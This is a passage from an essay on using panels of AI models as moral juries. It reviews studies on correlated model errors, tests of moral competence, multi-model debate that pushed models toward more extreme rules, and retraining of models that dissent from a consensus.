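| Whether one sentence follows from another (second set) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation is more plausible | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which chatbot response is better | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% | no estimate |

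A panel can still help someone who doesn't know which model is best. In the first row, the nine models were right 67.5 percent of the time on average, so the majority was a few points better than a model chosen at random. This matters for moral questions because finding the best model requires an answer key.

Human raters seem to be more independent than AI models. Kohli estimates that ten people doing the language tasks are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters, about twice the figure for the nine models.

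Less direct evidence suggests that models also err together on moral questions. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral problems to people and to several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. Each of these three agreed with the majority of people on 88 to 89 percent of the problems. If their departures from the human majority were independent, any two of them would agree about 80 percent of the time. They actually agreed 91 percent of the time on average, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.56 between their departures. With that correlation, any number of such models would count for fewer than two independent voters.

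These calculations treat the human majority as correct, which Machidon and colleagues do not. Where the models jointly disagree with people, they may share a mistake or an insight. The models also gave more similar reasons than people did. For example, when people judged an act to be wrong, they often disagreed about whether the problem was harm, dishonesty or a broken promise, while the models tended to pick the same principles.

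One possible explanation is that the models share a moral outlook. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of US adults, using a theory that divides moral concerns into types such as care and loyalty. Most models gave more weight than the average American to the concerns that liberals emphasize, and less to those that conservatives emphasize. More capable models differed more from the average. This suggests a common cause, so a panel that includes every major developer's model may still be one-sided, though it doesn't show that the models are wrong.

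### Are models competent moral judges?

Most tests of models' moral competence compare their verdicts with people's. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that 52 compared models with a reference standard, such as the judgments of a crowd or of experts. They object that when reasonable people disagree about a moral question, there may be no single correct answer to compare with. A model can also score well on such tests by predicting people's mistakes, just as a program that perfectly predicted how people do arithmetic would repeat the common mistake that division always makes numbers smaller.

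AI models match people's moral judgments closely when people mostly agree, which is when a jury is least necessary, but poorly when people are split. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. For each dilemma, they compared the share of people who found the behavior acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did. The best individual models were off by 25 percentage points on average, and a panel of models by 22. When people were almost evenly split, the panel was off by about 30 points, and even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". A panel that reproduced the split would represent people's opinions better, but that wouldn't show how often each voter is right, which is what the jury theorem depends on.

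Researchers can partly test a judge's competence without knowing the right answers, because a competent judge should give the same verdict when the wording changes in morally irrelevant ways. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 2,939 scenarios and nearly 30,000 altered versions. Even when the scenario stayed the same, DeepSeek V3 gave identical verdicts each time in only 86.6 percent of cases, and the alterations were most likely to change verdicts that were already unstable. Inconsistent verdicts show that a model is sometimes wrong, but a consistent model may be repeating the same mistake.

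In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) assessed moral reasoning instead of verdicts. They asked six AI models and some members of the public to identify the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. About 590 other people then compared pairs of answers without a reference standard, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn these choices into scores.

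On twelve scenarios from earlier studies, every model did at least as well as the public. The researchers then wrote twelve new scenarios with the relevant details hidden among irrelevant ones, and added answers from professional philosophers. On these scenarios, three of the six models did worse than the public at identifying the relevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on this task implies that an assessor would prefer its answer to the public's about 41 percent of the time. The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five tasks.

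These results don't establish that philosophers reason no better than other people. Kilov and colleagues used only the best of several answers from each group for each scenario, and the assessors were members of the public, who may not recognize expert reasoning. If the assessors share a blind spot, an answer that avoids it may lose votes. The models are at least a year and a half old, so the study is weak evidence about current ones. But it does show that competence on familiar moral puzzles need not carry over to new situations.

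### Letting models debate

If models lack independent information, they might still correct one another's reasoning. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave five models 1,000 dilemmas like those on the Moral Machine website. The models first voted separately. If they disagreed, they saw one another's votes and reasons and had up to five rounds to reach a consensus, which they did in 94.7 percent of all dilemmas.

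Todorov and colleagues measured how far the models' average effects, such as the preference for saving the young, were from those of the website's users. The average distance was 0.209 for the pooled first votes, 0.111 for one model alone, and between 0.277 and 0.373 for each of the other four. Pooling therefore brought the models closer to the users than four of the five were alone. For example, one model always saved people over animals, while another did so about 57 percent of the time. The five averaged about 81 percent, compared with 79 percent for the website's users.

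After the debate, the distance rose to 0.315. The models adopted simpler and more extreme rules, and saved people over animals about 98 percent of the time. The odds of changing a vote were about 27 times as high for models that began in the minority as for those in the majority. The model that had been closest to people moved furthest away from them. The final votes were much less independent than the first ones, so their near-unanimity adds little evidence that they were right.

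Todorov and colleagues decline to say that the debates made the models' decisions morally worse. This seems right, since the German ethics commission also gave human life priority over animal life, and a model that always follows this rule may be better than one that copies the website's users. Other changes are harder to defend. For example, by the study's estimates, the models tended to spare people crossing illegally over those crossing legally, unlike the website's users, and this tendency was even stronger after the debates.

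### Training models to agree

Researchers can also combine models' judgments without a debate. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, asked models to score 42,501 dilemmas from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable) under each of five moral theories. They combined the scores using a latent-truth model similar to Dawid and Skene's, adapted to scores on a scale.

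As in the earlier example of the church members, AI models that share a bias may get the most weight. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for coherence rather than the single true answer to each dilemma. In Kohli's first language task, where answers could be checked for correctness, Dawid and Skene's version of the method was right 70.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority.

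Yuan and colleagues then retrain the models that disagree most with the consensus, adjusting how those models represent the names of moral theories such as utilitarianism. This makes sense if a model misinterprets the theory. But if the dissenting model's answer reflects something the others missed, the retraining removes the disagreement that could have revealed their mistake.
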